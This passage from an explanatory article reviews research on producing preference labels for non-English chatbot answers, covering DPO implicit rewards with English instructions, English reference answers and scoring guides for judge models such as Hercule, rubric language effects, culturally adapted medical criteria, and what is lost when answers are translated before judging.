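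$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The part in brackets equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to an instruction, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The implicit reward, $\hat r$, is positive if preference training made an answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely.

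Dividing by the reference probability is especially useful across languages. An English-centred model gives almost any Bengali sentence a low probability, but it also did so before preference training, so the division cancels out much of the difference.

However, the derivation is exact only if training reached the optimum, which real training only approximates. The model's preference training also used English answers to English instructions. The derivation does not guarantee that the same ratio will be informative about a Spanish answer, so this has to be tested experimentally.

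### From ten samples to one label

Yang and colleagues began with a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had tuned it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 English comparisons with labels from AI models. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Take 3,000 English instructions from UltraFeedback and translate them into the target languages with Google Translate.
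2. Have the model write ten answers to each translated instruction.
3. Score each answer against the original English instruction.
4. Make the highest-scoring answer the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.
5. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, plus an extra term that raises the probability of the preferred answer, and repeat the process with the improved model.

The researchers use the English instruction only in step 3. In the training record, they attach the pair to the target-language instruction, so the model still learns to answer Spanish instructions in Spanish.

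An English instruction alone would suggest that the answer should also be in English, so the researchers put a sentence before it asking for an answer only in the target language unless the instruction explicitly says otherwise. For the shop, the scoring instruction would ask for an answer only in Spanish and then give the shop's request in English.

They also subtract a penalty for length, because models trained on preferences tend to drift towards longer answers. If $\mathcal{G}(x)$ is the English instruction with its added sentence and $|y|$ is the length of the answer, the full score is

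$$\mathcal{R}_c=\hat r(\mathcal{G}(x),y)-\alpha|y|.$$

The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each language, so that preferred and rejected answers would have nearly the same average length.

Suppose the model scores replies A and B from the shop, as well as C, a version of A padded to 400 characters. The table uses invented log-probabilities, with $\beta=0.1$ and a penalty of 0.001 per character.

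| | A (*usted*) | B (*tú*) | C (*usted*, padded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, tuned model | −40 | −38 | −150 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −46 | −41 | −158 |
| Difference | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Implicit reward (difference × 0.1) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| Length in characters | 90 | 88 | 400 |
| Length penalty | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.400 |
| Final score | 0.510 | 0.212 | 0.400 |

B is the most probable reply under both models, but preference training raised A's probability more than B's, so A gets a higher reward. The length penalty moves A ahead of C, which would otherwise have ranked first. A therefore becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one, which is the correct label for this pair.

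A real model might not give such clear numbers. If it hadn't connected "formal address" with *usted*, the ratios for A and B could be nearly equal or in the wrong order. But the score is at least able to separate the two replies, because the calculation uses the Spanish words.

After one round of training, the length penalty cut the average answer from 2,474 to 2,024 characters. The length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the advantage of longer answers, rose from 14.25% to 16.52%. The raw win rate fell from 23.07% to 21.86%, probably because judge models tend to score longer answers higher.

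### Comparing three ways to score an answer

Yang and colleagues trained the same model for one round with each of three ways of scoring answers. The first used the English instruction and the target-language answer, as above. The second used the target language for both. The third used the English instruction and an English translation of the answer, produced by a language model. A judge model then compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers on an extended version of X-AlpacaEval. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

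| | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.24 | 11.32 | 11.05 | 10.17 | 11.56 |
| English instruction, target-language answer | 20.46 | 14.52 | 16.00 | 14.54 | 17.08 |
| Both in the target language | 19.87 | 12.59 | 11.54 | 10.12 | 15.67 |
| Both in English, after translating the answer | 18.37 | 8.69 | 7.44 | 6.09 | 7.11 |

Pairing an English instruction with the original answer gave the best result in every language, with gains of 3.20 to 5.52 points. Keeping both in the target language helped in French and Spanish, barely helped in Russian, and made no difference in German. Translating the answer made the model worse in every language except English, where there was nothing to translate. The raw win rates follow the same pattern, except that Spanish rose slightly after translation, from 12.41% to 12.56%. Yang and colleagues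 suspect that translation distorted the answers' meaning and made the scores inaccurate.

All three scores are identical for English answers, so each run used the same English training pairs, yet the results in the English column range from 18.37% to 20.46%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs in other languages, though ordinary variation between training runs could also contribute. Differences of about two points can therefore arise even when the answers in a language are scored identically. The advantage of an English instruction over a target-language one is about that size in Spanish (1.93 points) and French (1.41), but more than twice as large in Russian (4.46) and German (4.42).

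Yang and colleagues also argue that target-language scoring works less well when the model is weaker in that language. The order of the gains fits this claim, since French started highest and gained most, followed by Spanish, Russian and German. But the four languages started within 1.4 points of each other, a narrow range to base a general rule on.

The comparison may also favour the English instructions because they were the originals, while the target-language versions came from Google Translate. A clumsy or wrong translation could have lowered a target-language score. In practice, the translation usually goes the other way. The Spanish shop writes its instruction in Spanish, and someone has to translate it into English before using this method. That translation might lose details that the English originals never had to convey, such as a regional expression.

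The English instruction also explicitly required answers in the target language. Some of its advantage may come from that requirement, which could have lowered the scores of off-target answers, rather than from the use of English. Adding the same requirement to a target-language instruction would help separate the two effects.

### How accurate were the labels, and how much did they help?

To check the labels themselves, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 pairs per language and asked which answer was better. It agreed with the implicit reward as follows:

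| Language | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English | 71% |
| French | 69% |
| German | 67% |
| Russian | 62% |
| Spanish | 61% |

Random labels would agree about half the time if there were no ties, so the labels carry some information, although 100 pairs are too few to rank the languages reliably. The results look better when compared with human agreement on similar tasks, for which Wu and colleagues cite 63% for English summaries, 67% for Spanish summaries and 63–66% for dialogue. But each pair here consists of the best and worst of ten answers, which should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary answers, so we'd expect higher agreement if the implicit reward were accurate.

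Labels of this quality can still improve a model. Training averages over thousands of pairs, so small improvements can add up unless the errors are consistent. Wu and colleagues similarly found that reward models barely better than simple baselines at predicting human ratings could still improve answers in other languages. Consistent errors are more harmful because repeated training strengthens them. If a model always prefers *tú*, for example, more pairs will make the problem worse.

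After two rounds of training on English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, the average length-controlled win rate rose from 12.27% to 18.24%, and the raw rate from 13.71% to 26.43%. The length-controlled win rate for English rose from 17.24% to 21.19%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The method also did better than an earlier one from the same group, which reached 13.91% in the same setting. The earlier method derives preference labels from the gap between a model's stronger and weaker languages and relies on the model to translate. The new method gained about half as much, from 12.12% to 15.29%, when it started from a model tuned with KTO, an alternative to DPO that needs only good or bad ratings.

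In the second round, the average length-controlled win rate was 18.24% when the fixed reference was the original model from before any preference training. With the model from the previous round as the reference, it was 16.74%, and the answers were longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a moving reference lets the reward drift towards the model's own habits. This is a general risk when a model labels its own answers. A fixed reference reduces the risk but can't correct mistakes that were in the English reward from the start.

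### Bengali, Swahili and Thai

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues applied two rounds of the method to English and three languages in which Llama 3 was generally weaker. The raw win rates rose in all of them, but the length-controlled rates were less impressive.

| Language | Raw win rate, before | Raw win rate, after | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
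| Bengali | 4.35% | 14.09% | 2.95% | 7.85% |
| Swahili | 3.43% | 6.28% | 2.61% | 3.21% |
| Thai | 14.17% | 29.55% | 10.29% | 23.19% |
| English | 17.35% | 32.06% | 17.24% | 17.68% |

Thai made large gains on both measures. Bengali more than doubled its length-controlled rate but still lost more than nine in ten comparisons. Swahili's raw rate nearly doubled, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 0.6 points, which could be noise. English's length-controlled rate rose to 21.96% after the first round, then lost nearly all of that gain in the second, while its raw rate kept rising.

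Low-resource languages therefore benefited very unevenly. A model can only choose among the answers it writes, so if all ten Swahili answers are poor, even a perfect label will only identify the least bad one. The researchers checked the labels against GPT-4o only in the five better-resourced languages, so we can't tell whether Swahili gained so little because of poor labels, poor answers or both.

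### What these results can't establish

No native speakers judged the labels or the trained models in Yang and colleagues' study. GPT-4o checked the labels, and judge models decided the win rates. The original English preferences also came from AI models. *PRIMEAPE* showed that judge models tend to agree with each other more than with human annotators, so the reward and the judge models could both favour responses that a Spanish speaker would reject. Wu and colleagues did use human judges, and their results for Spanish dialogue were much weaker than for Spanish summaries.

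The finding also applies to a particular kind of judge, an implicit reward that compares two sets of probabilities from a small model that learned its preferences in English. A large judge model that writes out its reasoning, or an annotator who understands both languages, would not necessarily benefit from an English instruction for the same reason. Llama 3 8B was also weak for its time. After training, it had an average length-controlled win rate of 18.24%, compared with 48.20% on the same test for GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. A model that understands Spanish instructions well may gain little from reading them in English.

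### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies offer indirect evidence that suggests caution about low-resource languages. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 English preference pairs, including both answers, into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. They kept the English labels and trained three small models with ordinary DPO on the English and translated pairs together. All three models beat versions of themselves without preference training in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, but lost to them in Swahili and Bengali.

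The researchers then tried their own method, CRPO, which ranks four answers to each target-language instruction in this order: the preferred target-language answer, the preferred English answer, the rejected target-language answer and the rejected English answer. This ranking lets the model use the English pair as a guide while still learning that the best answer is in the user's language. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the same model without preference training, so a rate below 50% means the trained model did worse.

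| Model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

CRPO helped in every case, but only three of the six results were above 50%. The judge was again a model, this time from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

These results don't directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose method Lee and colleagues did not include in their main comparison. Lee and colleagues trained on translated answers, while Yang and colleagues scored answers that the model had written in the target language. This difference may partly explain why Bengali improved in one study and deteriorated under ordinary DPO in the other, though the two studies also measured success against different opponents. The newer study does show that an English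 label can do harm when developers attach it to translated text in a language the model knows poorly.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks. Averaged over nine models, training in one language transferred well to others, but less so to lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where training data in the language itself helped more. English was often not the best language to transfer from. For two Qwen models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other language did. Transfer is probably harder for preference labels than these results suggest, because preferences can depend on tone and style, unlike the correctness of a solution.

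*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) still cites the work on English-trained reward models as evidence that they can help developers start evaluating answers in other languages. But it distinguishes qualities that mean much the same in every language, such as factual accuracy, from those that depend on the language and the situation, such as formality. The shop's English instruction can specify formal address, but a judge applying it in Korean has to know which of several levels of politeness suits a shop writing to a customer, and the English wording doesn't indicate which.

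## Do English reference answers and scoring guides improve the labels?

An English reference answer and scoring guide can give a judge more help than an English instruction alone. In the arrangement for which Doddapaneni and colleagues built Hercule, the instruction and the answer stay in the target language. In their notation, slightly adapted, the judge is a function

$$f(P^{t}, C^{en}, R^{en}, A^{t}) \rightarrow (F^{en}, s),$$

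where $P$ is the instruction, $C$ the scoring guide, $R$ the reference answer, $A$ the answer to be judged and $F$ the written feedback. The superscripts mark the language, $t$ for target and $en$ for English. The score $s$ runs from 1 to 5.

An English reference answer mostly conveys content, so if form matters, someone has to think of describing it in the scoring guide. In the shop example, the reference contains "your order", which could correspond to *su pedido* or *tu pedido*, so it can't help the judge choose between replies A and B. The guide can, because it explicitly requires formal address for the top mark.

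English references require less work because developers can take them from existing datasets or have a strong model write them, and each one serves every target language. A test with 500 instructions in six languages needs 500 English references, but 3,000 if each language has its own, and someone who knows the language has to check every one. Target-language references also take up more of a judge model's limited context window. For example, the Llama models need many more tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text) for a sentence in Telugu or Bengali script than for the same sentence in English.

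### Building the test and the judge

To measure how well this arrangement works, Doddapaneni and colleagues built a test called RECON:

1. They collected 500 English prompts written by people, half from a test called BigGenBench and half from five other sources. The tasks include planning, reasoning, creative writing and factual questions.
2. GPT-4o wrote a criterion for each prompt and described what an answer would need for each score from 1 to 5. The researchers checked these guides.
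3. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer that deserved a 5.
4. With the reference in view, GPT-4o wrote another answer that deserved a particular score. The target scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked that each answer fitted its score.
5. Six translators, one per language, put the prompts into Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu by hand. GPT-4o translated the answers, and people corrected the translations.

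Translation could easily have spoiled the test, because if a translator corrected a wrong sum, an answer scored 2 might then deserve a 4 while its recorded score stayed at 2. The researchers therefore told annotators to keep the errors in low-scoring answers. But every answer was originally written in English, so RECON can't contain many mistakes that arise only when a chatbot writes in the target language, such as the *tú* in reply B.

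Hercule is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, trained separately for each language. The researchers took an existing English collection of graded answers, had GPT-4o translate the instructions and answers, and left everything else in English. This gave them 100,000 training examples per language. Human experts checked 100 translations in each language and rejected fewer than 5%.

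### How much does the reference add?

The table shows how closely four judges matched RECON's intended scores, measured by weighted kappa. All but the third had the English reference.

| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, trained on English graded answers | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
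| Llama 8B, trained on target-language answers, no reference | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Hercule 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Hercule beat GPT-4o, the best of three large models that had no special training, in every language. Most of Hercule's success seems to come from training. The trained Llama model did about as well without a reference as GPT-4o did with one. Adding the English reference raised kappa by 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the language. Doddapaneni and colleagues give no score for the same small model before training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training exactly.

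The language of the training answers mattered much more in some languages than in others. Training on English answers gave a kappa within 0.06 of Hercule's in German and French but failed almost completely in Hindi, with a kappa of 0.08. The researchers don't explain the Hindi result, which may reflect a technical fault rather than the model's grasp of Hindi.

For French, the researchers also tried a translated reference. It gave a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the English reference, a difference too small to favour either. They did not repeat this in the other languages because of translation costs and the limit on text length. The evidence that English references work as well as target-language ones therefore comes only from French, a well-resourced European language.

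The benefit of a reference is also probably smaller in practice. GPT-4o saw the reference when it wrote RECON's answers, so the differences between an answer and the reference are a good guide to the intended score. A real chatbot hasn't seen the reference and may give an equally good answer that looks nothing like it. Hercule had a further advantage over the untrained judges because it was trained on answers made in much the same way as RECON's.

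### Agreement with native speakers

A second experiment used answers from three ordinary chatbots. In each of four Indian languages, three native speakers scored 100 answers, and the researchers compared their average with the judges' scores. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

| Language | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Hercule 8B | Agreement among the native speakers |
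|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Telugu | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Urdu | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Among these judges, Hercule ranked first in three languages and third in Hindi. With only 100 answers, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.82, so Hercule's lead over the larger Llama model in Telugu could be due to chance.

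It may seem odd that a judge can agree with the speakers more than they agree with each other. The reason is that the judge is compared with an average of three people, which smooths out individual quirks. If the last column gives the typical correlation $r$ between two speakers, a judge that perfectly tracked what the speakers have in common would have a correlation with their average of

$$\sqrt{\frac{3r}{1+2r}},$$

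or about 0.80 in Bengali and Hindi, 0.84 in Telugu and 0.85 in Urdu. By that standard, Hercule is close to the maximum in Urdu and far below it in Bengali and Hindi.

The speakers also had instructions to score each answer only on the criterion for that prompt, and not to dwell on minor grammatical errors when the criterion was factual accuracy. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether Hercule detects clumsy Telugu.

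### When the judge ignores the reference

Doddapaneni and colleagues read cases where Hercule's scores were off by two points or more. On reasoning questions, Hercule often generated its own solution instead of using the reference. These solutions were usually right in German and French but often wrong in the lower-resource languages.

In one prompt, six people must be seated at a round table so that everyone gets the neighbours they want. The answer being graded puts Frank next to Ben, the one person he wants to avoid. With the same English reference both times, Hercule gave this answer a 2 in French and a 5 in Telugu, where it described the seating plan as perfect.

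The reference answer is also wrong. Five of the guests asked for neighbours that would put the five of them in a closed ring, which leaves no seat for Frank, so the puzzle has no solution. The reference seats Frank between Anna and Eve, who had asked to sit together. It is still better than the answer being judged, but a judge that compared every answer with it would mark down one that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

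### Languages outside the training data

A developer who needs labels in a new language may not have 100,000 training examples, so the researchers tested each version of Hercule on the five languages it had not been trained to judge.

| Test language | GPT-4o | Judge trained on one of the other five languages | Judge trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.64 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.74 |
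| German | 0.66 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.75 |
| French | 0.65 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.64 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 0.61 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.69 |
| Urdu | 0.64 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.74 |

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that the trained judges transfer well and clearly outperform large commercial models. This is true for German, French, Hindi and Urdu, but in Bengali and Telugu a judge trained on another language did about as well as GPT-4o or slightly worse. They also merged the six versions into one by combining their weights, which nearly preserved the average (0.72) but lowered Telugu from 0.69 to 0.64. About 20% of the Telugu examples exceeded Hercule's length limit, compared with about 5% in Bengali, so part of the weakness in Telugu comes from how the model splits up text.

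### From scores to preference labels

Hercule scores one answer at a time, while reward models and DPO need pairs. The usual conversion is simple: the judge scores both answers to an instruction, the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. With a guide that reserves the top mark for formal address, the shop's two replies might fare as follows:

| | Score for A (*usted*) | Score for B (*tú*) | Label |
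|---|---|---|---|
| The judge checks the form of address | 5 | 3 | A ≻ B |
| The judge overlooks it | 5 | 5 | tie |
| The judge overlooks it and finds B friendlier | 4 | 5 | B ≻ A |

Ties are common because there are only five possible scores. If the judge gives score $k$ with probability $p_k$ and the two scores are independent, the chance of a tie is $\sum_k p_k^2$. That is 20% if the judge uses all five scores equally often, and 36% if it gives a 5 to 40% of answers, a 4 to another 40% and a 3 to the rest. Two answers to the same instruction are often similar in quality, which makes ties even more common.

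Judges that score too high make the problem worse, and Hercule's errors tended to be in that direction. If a judge adds a point to every answer, a 3 and a 2 become a 4 and a 3, and the label doesn't change. But 5 is the maximum, so a 5 and a 4 both end up as 5. This loses labels between good answers, which are the ones a developer needs most once a chatbot is competent. Averaging several scores for each answer or asking the judge to compare tied answers directly can recover some of them.

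A high kappa on scores therefore doesn't guarantee good preference labels, and Doddapaneni and colleagues didn't test Hercule on pairs. Some evidence supports asking the judge to choose directly. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* summarises a study of chatbots in Indian languages in which the average kappa between judge models and people was 0.49 for choices between two answers and 0.31 for separate scores. Scoring and choosing offer different options, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much is lost by scoring.

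### Which language should the guide be in?

Many developers write the guide in English for practical reasons. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center did so when evaluating Salamandra, its family of models for 35 European languages (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). The judge, Prometheus-2 8x7B, read the question and answer in Spanish, Catalan, Basque or Galician, with the instructions and guide in English and no reference answer. Prometheus-2 had learned to judge from English prompts in a fixed format, and the developers found that keeping this format was key to making it follow the criteria and return a machine-readable score. They wrote a separate guide for each task, with either a five-point scale or a score of 0 or 1. The 0 or 1 scores are a poor source of preference labels because two independent scores would tie at least half the time. The developers had not yet completed a reliable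 human evaluation to compare the scores with.

The legal study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, adds a reference answer in the target language to its English prompt.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* is the broadest comparison of English and target-language prompts. The researchers ran four open judge models on translation, summarisation, question answering and mathematics in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. They compared nine ways of prompting and collected more than a million scores. The judges mostly scored human-written reference texts, so that differences in score would reflect the judge and the prompt more than text quality.

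The "monolingual" prompt puts the instructions, guide and score descriptions in the target language. The "cross-lingual" prompt keeps them in English and includes an instruction for the judge to apply the criteria it would use for English text, without penalising the answer for being in another language. The researchers had one dataset for comparison with human scores outside English, made up of machine translations in 11 African languages.

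| Judge | Change in average score, from plain English prompt to monolingual | Correlation with human scores, cross-lingual prompt | Correlation with human scores, monolingual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.326 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.335 | 0.356 |

On identical texts, the target-language prompt raised the scores Gemma gave and lowered those the other three models gave. The contrast was sharpest in some African languages, such as Yorùbá, where Aya's average fell by 2.16 points out of 5 while Gemma's rose by 0.76. Gemma's gains partly reflect its unusually low scores with the plain English prompt, where it gave correct answers an average of only 2.29. It scored them higher with most other prompts.

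As with reward scores, a shift that applies equally to both answers doesn't change the preference label. The judges' correlations with human scores are more informative, and they show no clear advantage for English prompts. Three of the four judges matched human scores slightly better with the target-language prompt, but Aya did much worse with it, so the averages are almost equal, at 0.37 for English and 0.36 for the target language. The study's headline averages, 0.422 and 0.366, show a larger advantage for English, but they include two datasets that are entirely in English.

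Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some languages, so poor translations may explain part of Aya's fall. The human scores also measure translation quality, and the same pattern may not hold for choices between chatbot answers. It is safest for developers to test scoring guides in different languages on the judge they intend to use.

The effect of a guide's wording can depend on its language. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 rules for counsellors in support conversations and phrased each in four ways: as a plain requirement, as a double negative with the same meaning, with a condition and with an exception. Six inexpensive judge models applied the rules in Korean and in English to the same Korean conversations. The average agreement (kappa) between models from different companies was 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 with English ones.

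Most of the trouble came from complicated sentences. On short test conversations, kappa for plain requirements was 0.83 in Korean and 0.89 in English, but for double negatives it was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. One Korean rule required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then marked the rule as broken. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made such reversals. Its verdicts on a plain rule and on a double negative with the same meaning differed in 3.5% of the short Korean conversations when the rules were in Korean, and in none when the rules were in English.

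Han and Kim used no human labels, so the higher agreement with English rules doesn't prove that the verdicts were better. Claude also drafted all the rules, and no person reviewed the Korean. Still, the study suggests an easy precaution for guides in any language, which is to write "The reply uses formal address" instead of "The reply does not fail to use formal address".

An English guide may also favour English answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks on a medical test with English guides, in which English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish ones. Translating the guides into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish answers, though higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. But if a judge's labels are used to train a chatbot for Spanish customers, a preference for English would be a serious fault, because it would reward answers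 in the wrong language.

### Answers that are right in another place

The main objection to English anchors is that a reference answer or guide written in English usually reflects the institutions and values of an English-speaking country, so an answer that is right elsewhere may lose marks for differing from it. Translating the guide doesn't solve this, because the translation keeps the same assumptions.

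In one RECON example, a teacher in northern India eats meat, but everyone near his school is vegetarian for religious reasons, and the one landlord willing to take him wants him to keep his diet secret. The chatbot must pick the four most important considerations from a list of twelve. Full marks require one particular set of four, which the scoring guide links to "universal ethical values". One of the four is whether a religion that supports such discrimination should be abolished. Hercule gave a 4 to a German answer that chose four different considerations, and Doddapaneni and colleagues present this as the judge ignoring the reference. But many people, in India and elsewhere, would choose differently from the reference for good reasons.

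Medicine offers more systematic evidence. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated the conversations into Japanese, had GPT-4.1 answer them and graded the answers against the original English criteria. The overall score was 0.446, against 0.479 for English answers, and the score for following instructions fell from 0.631 to 0.395. The researchers report that the grader often flagged suitable Japanese answers for departing from the criteria's exact wording. The Japanese answers may also have been worse, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

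The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the material. It classified 82% of the conversations but only 39% of the criteria as suitable for Japan without changes. No doctor checked this classification, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A later study does separate the scoring guide from the reference answer. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had doctors adapt 79 HealthBench conversations and about 1,000 criteria to Japanese practice. For example, they replaced foreign emergency numbers with Japan's 119 and American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones. Simple substitutions would sometimes have introduced errors. In a case about cough syrup, changing only the drug's name would have penalised a true statement about the ingredients of the Japanese product.

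The researchers compared these criteria with a plain Japanese translation of the originals. On the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts on identical answers flipped. Grading the same material twice changed 7.3% of verdicts, so random variation doesn't explain about ten percentage points of the flips. Some of these come from clearer wording or corrected errors, because the doctors changed more than cultural details. Adaptation also reduced wrongful penalties on the adapted negative criteria by 7.1 points.

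The ranking of 18 chatbots changed little between the two versions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of chatbots switched order. The translated guide was nearly good enough for deciding which chatbot is better overall. Preference labels are more vulnerable to errors in the guide because each label depends on a single pair of answers. Suppose a guide written for the United States gives points for telling the user to call 911. If both answers tell a Japanese user to call 119, the correct number in Japan, both lose the same points and the label doesn't change. But if one answer says 119 and the other says 911, the guide rewards the 911 answer, which could be fatal for the user.

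Adapting a guide takes less work than writing one from scratch. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria using web searches, and specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of them and rewrote 4.4%. Two other doctors, who didn't know where each text had come from, approved 93.6% of the results without changes. Starting from a draft may have made the specialists too accepting, as happened with the suggested labels described earlier. The method also depends on experts who know both the subject and the country. For a shop, that could be one experienced employee who reads the English guide and marks anything a local customer would find wrong.

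## What is lost when the answer is translated before it is judged?

When the scoring guide is in English, the judge still has the Spanish replies and can check them for *usted*. Under translate-then-judge, the judge gets only the English translations, in which the shop's two replies are worded identically even though only A follows the instruction to use formal address.

No judge can recover the difference from that English text. Let $T(y)$ be the translation of a text $y$, and let $s$ be any rule for scoring an English answer to an English instruction. Then

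$$T(A)=T(B)\;\Rightarrow\;s(T(x),T(A))=s(T(x),T(B)).$$

When two answers have identical translations, every scoring rule gives them the same score, so a stronger judge does no better on that pair than a weak one. A judge who has to choose can only guess, and will be right half the time. If a share $q$ of the pairs in a dataset have identical translations, the best accuracy a judge can expect is $1-q/2$, which is 95% if one pair in ten is affected and 80% if four in ten are.

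Losing this distinction also affects training. If the judge declares a tie, developers often drop the pair, and the chatbot learns nothing about *usted* from it. If the judge guesses, about half the labels favour each reply, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when both get the same score, so the reward model learns to ignore the form of address even when the instruction specifies it.

A translator may word the two replies slightly differently, such as "We are sorry" in one and "We regret" in the other. If the judge then prefers one, the label reflects the translator's choice of words. A translator could also add a note such as "formal address" to distinguish A from B, but this only helps with features someone has thought to mark.

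### Which instructions survive translation?

How much this matters depends on what the user asked for. The examples below are for the Spanish shop.

| The instruction asks for | Spanish answer or answers | In English |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | *Llame al 112* / *Llame al 911* | "Call 112" / "Call 911": still different |
| Steps in order | *Cierre la caja y pegue la etiqueta* | "Close the box and stick on the label": same order |
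| Formal address | *su pedido* / *tu pedido* | both "your order" |
| Correct spelling | *El envío se retrasó* / *El embío se retrasó* | both "The shipment was delayed" |
| Mexican vocabulary | *computadora* / *ordenador* | both "computer" |
| An answer in Spanish | *Lamentamos el retraso* / *Nous regrettons le retard* | both "We regret the delay" |
| A rhyme | *Tu pedido no ha llegado, / pero ya está reembolsado* | "Your order has not arrived, but it has already been refunded": no rhyme |
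| Exactly five words | *Su pedido llegará mañana temprano* | "Your order will arrive early tomorrow": six words |

Translation usually preserves facts and steps, but not always. A Spanish *billón* is a million million, so a careless translator who writes "billion" makes the figure a thousand times too small. Translation also removes differences in formality, spelling, regional vocabulary and choice of language, so an answer that gets these right and one that gets them wrong become the same text. It can also make an answer that follows an instruction about rhyme or word count appear to break it.

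Some requirements, such as answering in the right language, are easy to check on the original text but impossible to check on an English translation. *Translate-R1* (2026), a study of training models to use a translation tool, uses a judge model to rate whether an answer to an instruction is in English, mixed or in the target language. An answer in English earns no reward, however good its content. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of adapting translations to their readers, the judge model separately flags any output in the wrong language.

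### Repairs and damage

A translator can also change how good an answer looks, in either direction. Suppose the chatbot produces these two replies:

- Reply D: *Lamentamos el retraso. Si usted lo desea, le devolvemos el dinero.*
- Reply E: *Lamentamos mucho la retraso de su pedido. Si usted querer, le devolvemos todo su dinero hoy.*

D is correct but plain. E has the wrong article (*la retraso*) and an unconjugated verb (*usted querer*), so few shops would send it to a customer. A fluent translator will probably turn E into "We are very sorry for the delay to your order. If you wish, we will refund all your money today." In English, E is the warmer and more specific reply, so the label changes from D ≻ E to E ≻ D.

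The opposite error can occur when a polite reply leaves out the word *usted*, as is common in Spanish: *Si lo prefiere, le devolvemos el dinero*. Formal "you" takes the same verb forms as "he" and "she" in Spanish, so a machine translator that misses the context could produce "If he prefers, we will give him the money back", which makes no sense as a reply to the customer. The version with *tú* doesn't have this ambiguity and is translated correctly, so a judge would probably prefer it. This error only affects formal replies, and training on many such labels would teach the chatbot to use *tú*.

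Whether a label changes depends on how unevenly the translation treats the two answers, as these invented scores show:

| | Better answer, original | Worse answer, original | Better answer, translated | Worse answer, translated | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator repairs the worse answer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | reversed |
| Translator damages the better answer | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | reversed |
| Translator damages both equally | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | unchanged |

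Translation errors tend to narrow the difference in quality between answers that the label is meant to record, so they don't simply average out. A fluent translator can improve a clumsy answer more than a good one, and a poor translator can do more damage to a good answer.

### The same answers judged twice

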